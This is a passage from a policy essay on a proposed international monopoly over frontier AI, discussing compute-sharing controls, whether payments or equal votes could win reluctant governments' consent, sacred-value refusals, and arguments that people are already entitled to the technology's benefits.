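Online access is less risky, though not completely safe. The monopolist could watch for misuse and block dangerous requests, but Ho and colleagues note that a widely used model may be hard to protect from imitation. Inspections can also leak secrets, so Trager and colleagues would have national regulators, not international inspectors, deal with companies directly to reassure the countries that host leading laboratories.

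As a compromise on compute, cloud providers could check what kind of work members run on shared machines, and future chips might carry built-in controls. Dennis and colleagues concede that such conditions can undermine the independence that sharing was supposed to support. A foreign body would decide what a member could do with chips on its own territory.

They recommend starting with internet infrastructure and with narrow applications for health care and farming, which carry little risk. This is sensible development policy, and for a poor country it may be worth more than a frontier model. But it gives a state little protection against a monopolist, because better broadband cannot replace a model that the monopolist has switched off. A monopolist has to rely more on money and votes to reassure its members as it contains its technology more strictly.

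### When the right is not for sale

Some governments might refuse any payment, even a large and well-guaranteed one. The Congolese objection to being "mere users" of AI and India's claim to its own models suggest this, but neither government was responding to an offer of payment. A government that would accept payment also has reason to say it wouldn't, in the hope of a better offer.

Some evidence suggests that offering money can make such refusals firmer. In 2010 the psychologist Morteza Dehghani and colleagues published experiments on how Iranians judged proposals to end their country's nuclear programme. A small minority treated the programme as a sacred value, something they would not trade for any material benefit. Adding money to a proposed deal made these people disapprove of it more. The experiments tested members of the public rather than negotiators, but leaders who have told voters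 that AI is a matter of national dignity may face the same reaction.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give another reason to refuse. They argue that everyone is already entitled to benefit materially from transformative technology. One of their examples is the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Many women and children died who could have been saved by the forceps. If people are entitled to share in such inventions, a monopolist that offered them cheap medicine in exchange for their country's rights would be asking them to give up those rights for something it already owed them.

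The paper acknowledges that the human rights part of this argument weakens once people's basic needs are met, so it supports Bangladesh's claim better than Canada's. The paper also treats the claim to benefit as distinct from a right to a say in how the technology is governed. A monopolist could give everyone the benefits they were owed and still leave most countries with no influence over the technology.

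Better payment terms cannot persuade a government that sincerely considers the right beyond price, but negotiators can ask it to give up less by setting an end date or a higher limit. They could also make sure the ban applies equally to the United States and China, since a country may accept a shared restriction that it would find humiliating to accept alone. Votes may help more than money, because they let a government tell its people that it shares control of frontier AI. An equal vote would be more convincing than the small shares in Forethought's plan. If India still insisted on training frontier systems at home, negotiators would have to leave it out or settle for an arrangement without a monopoly.
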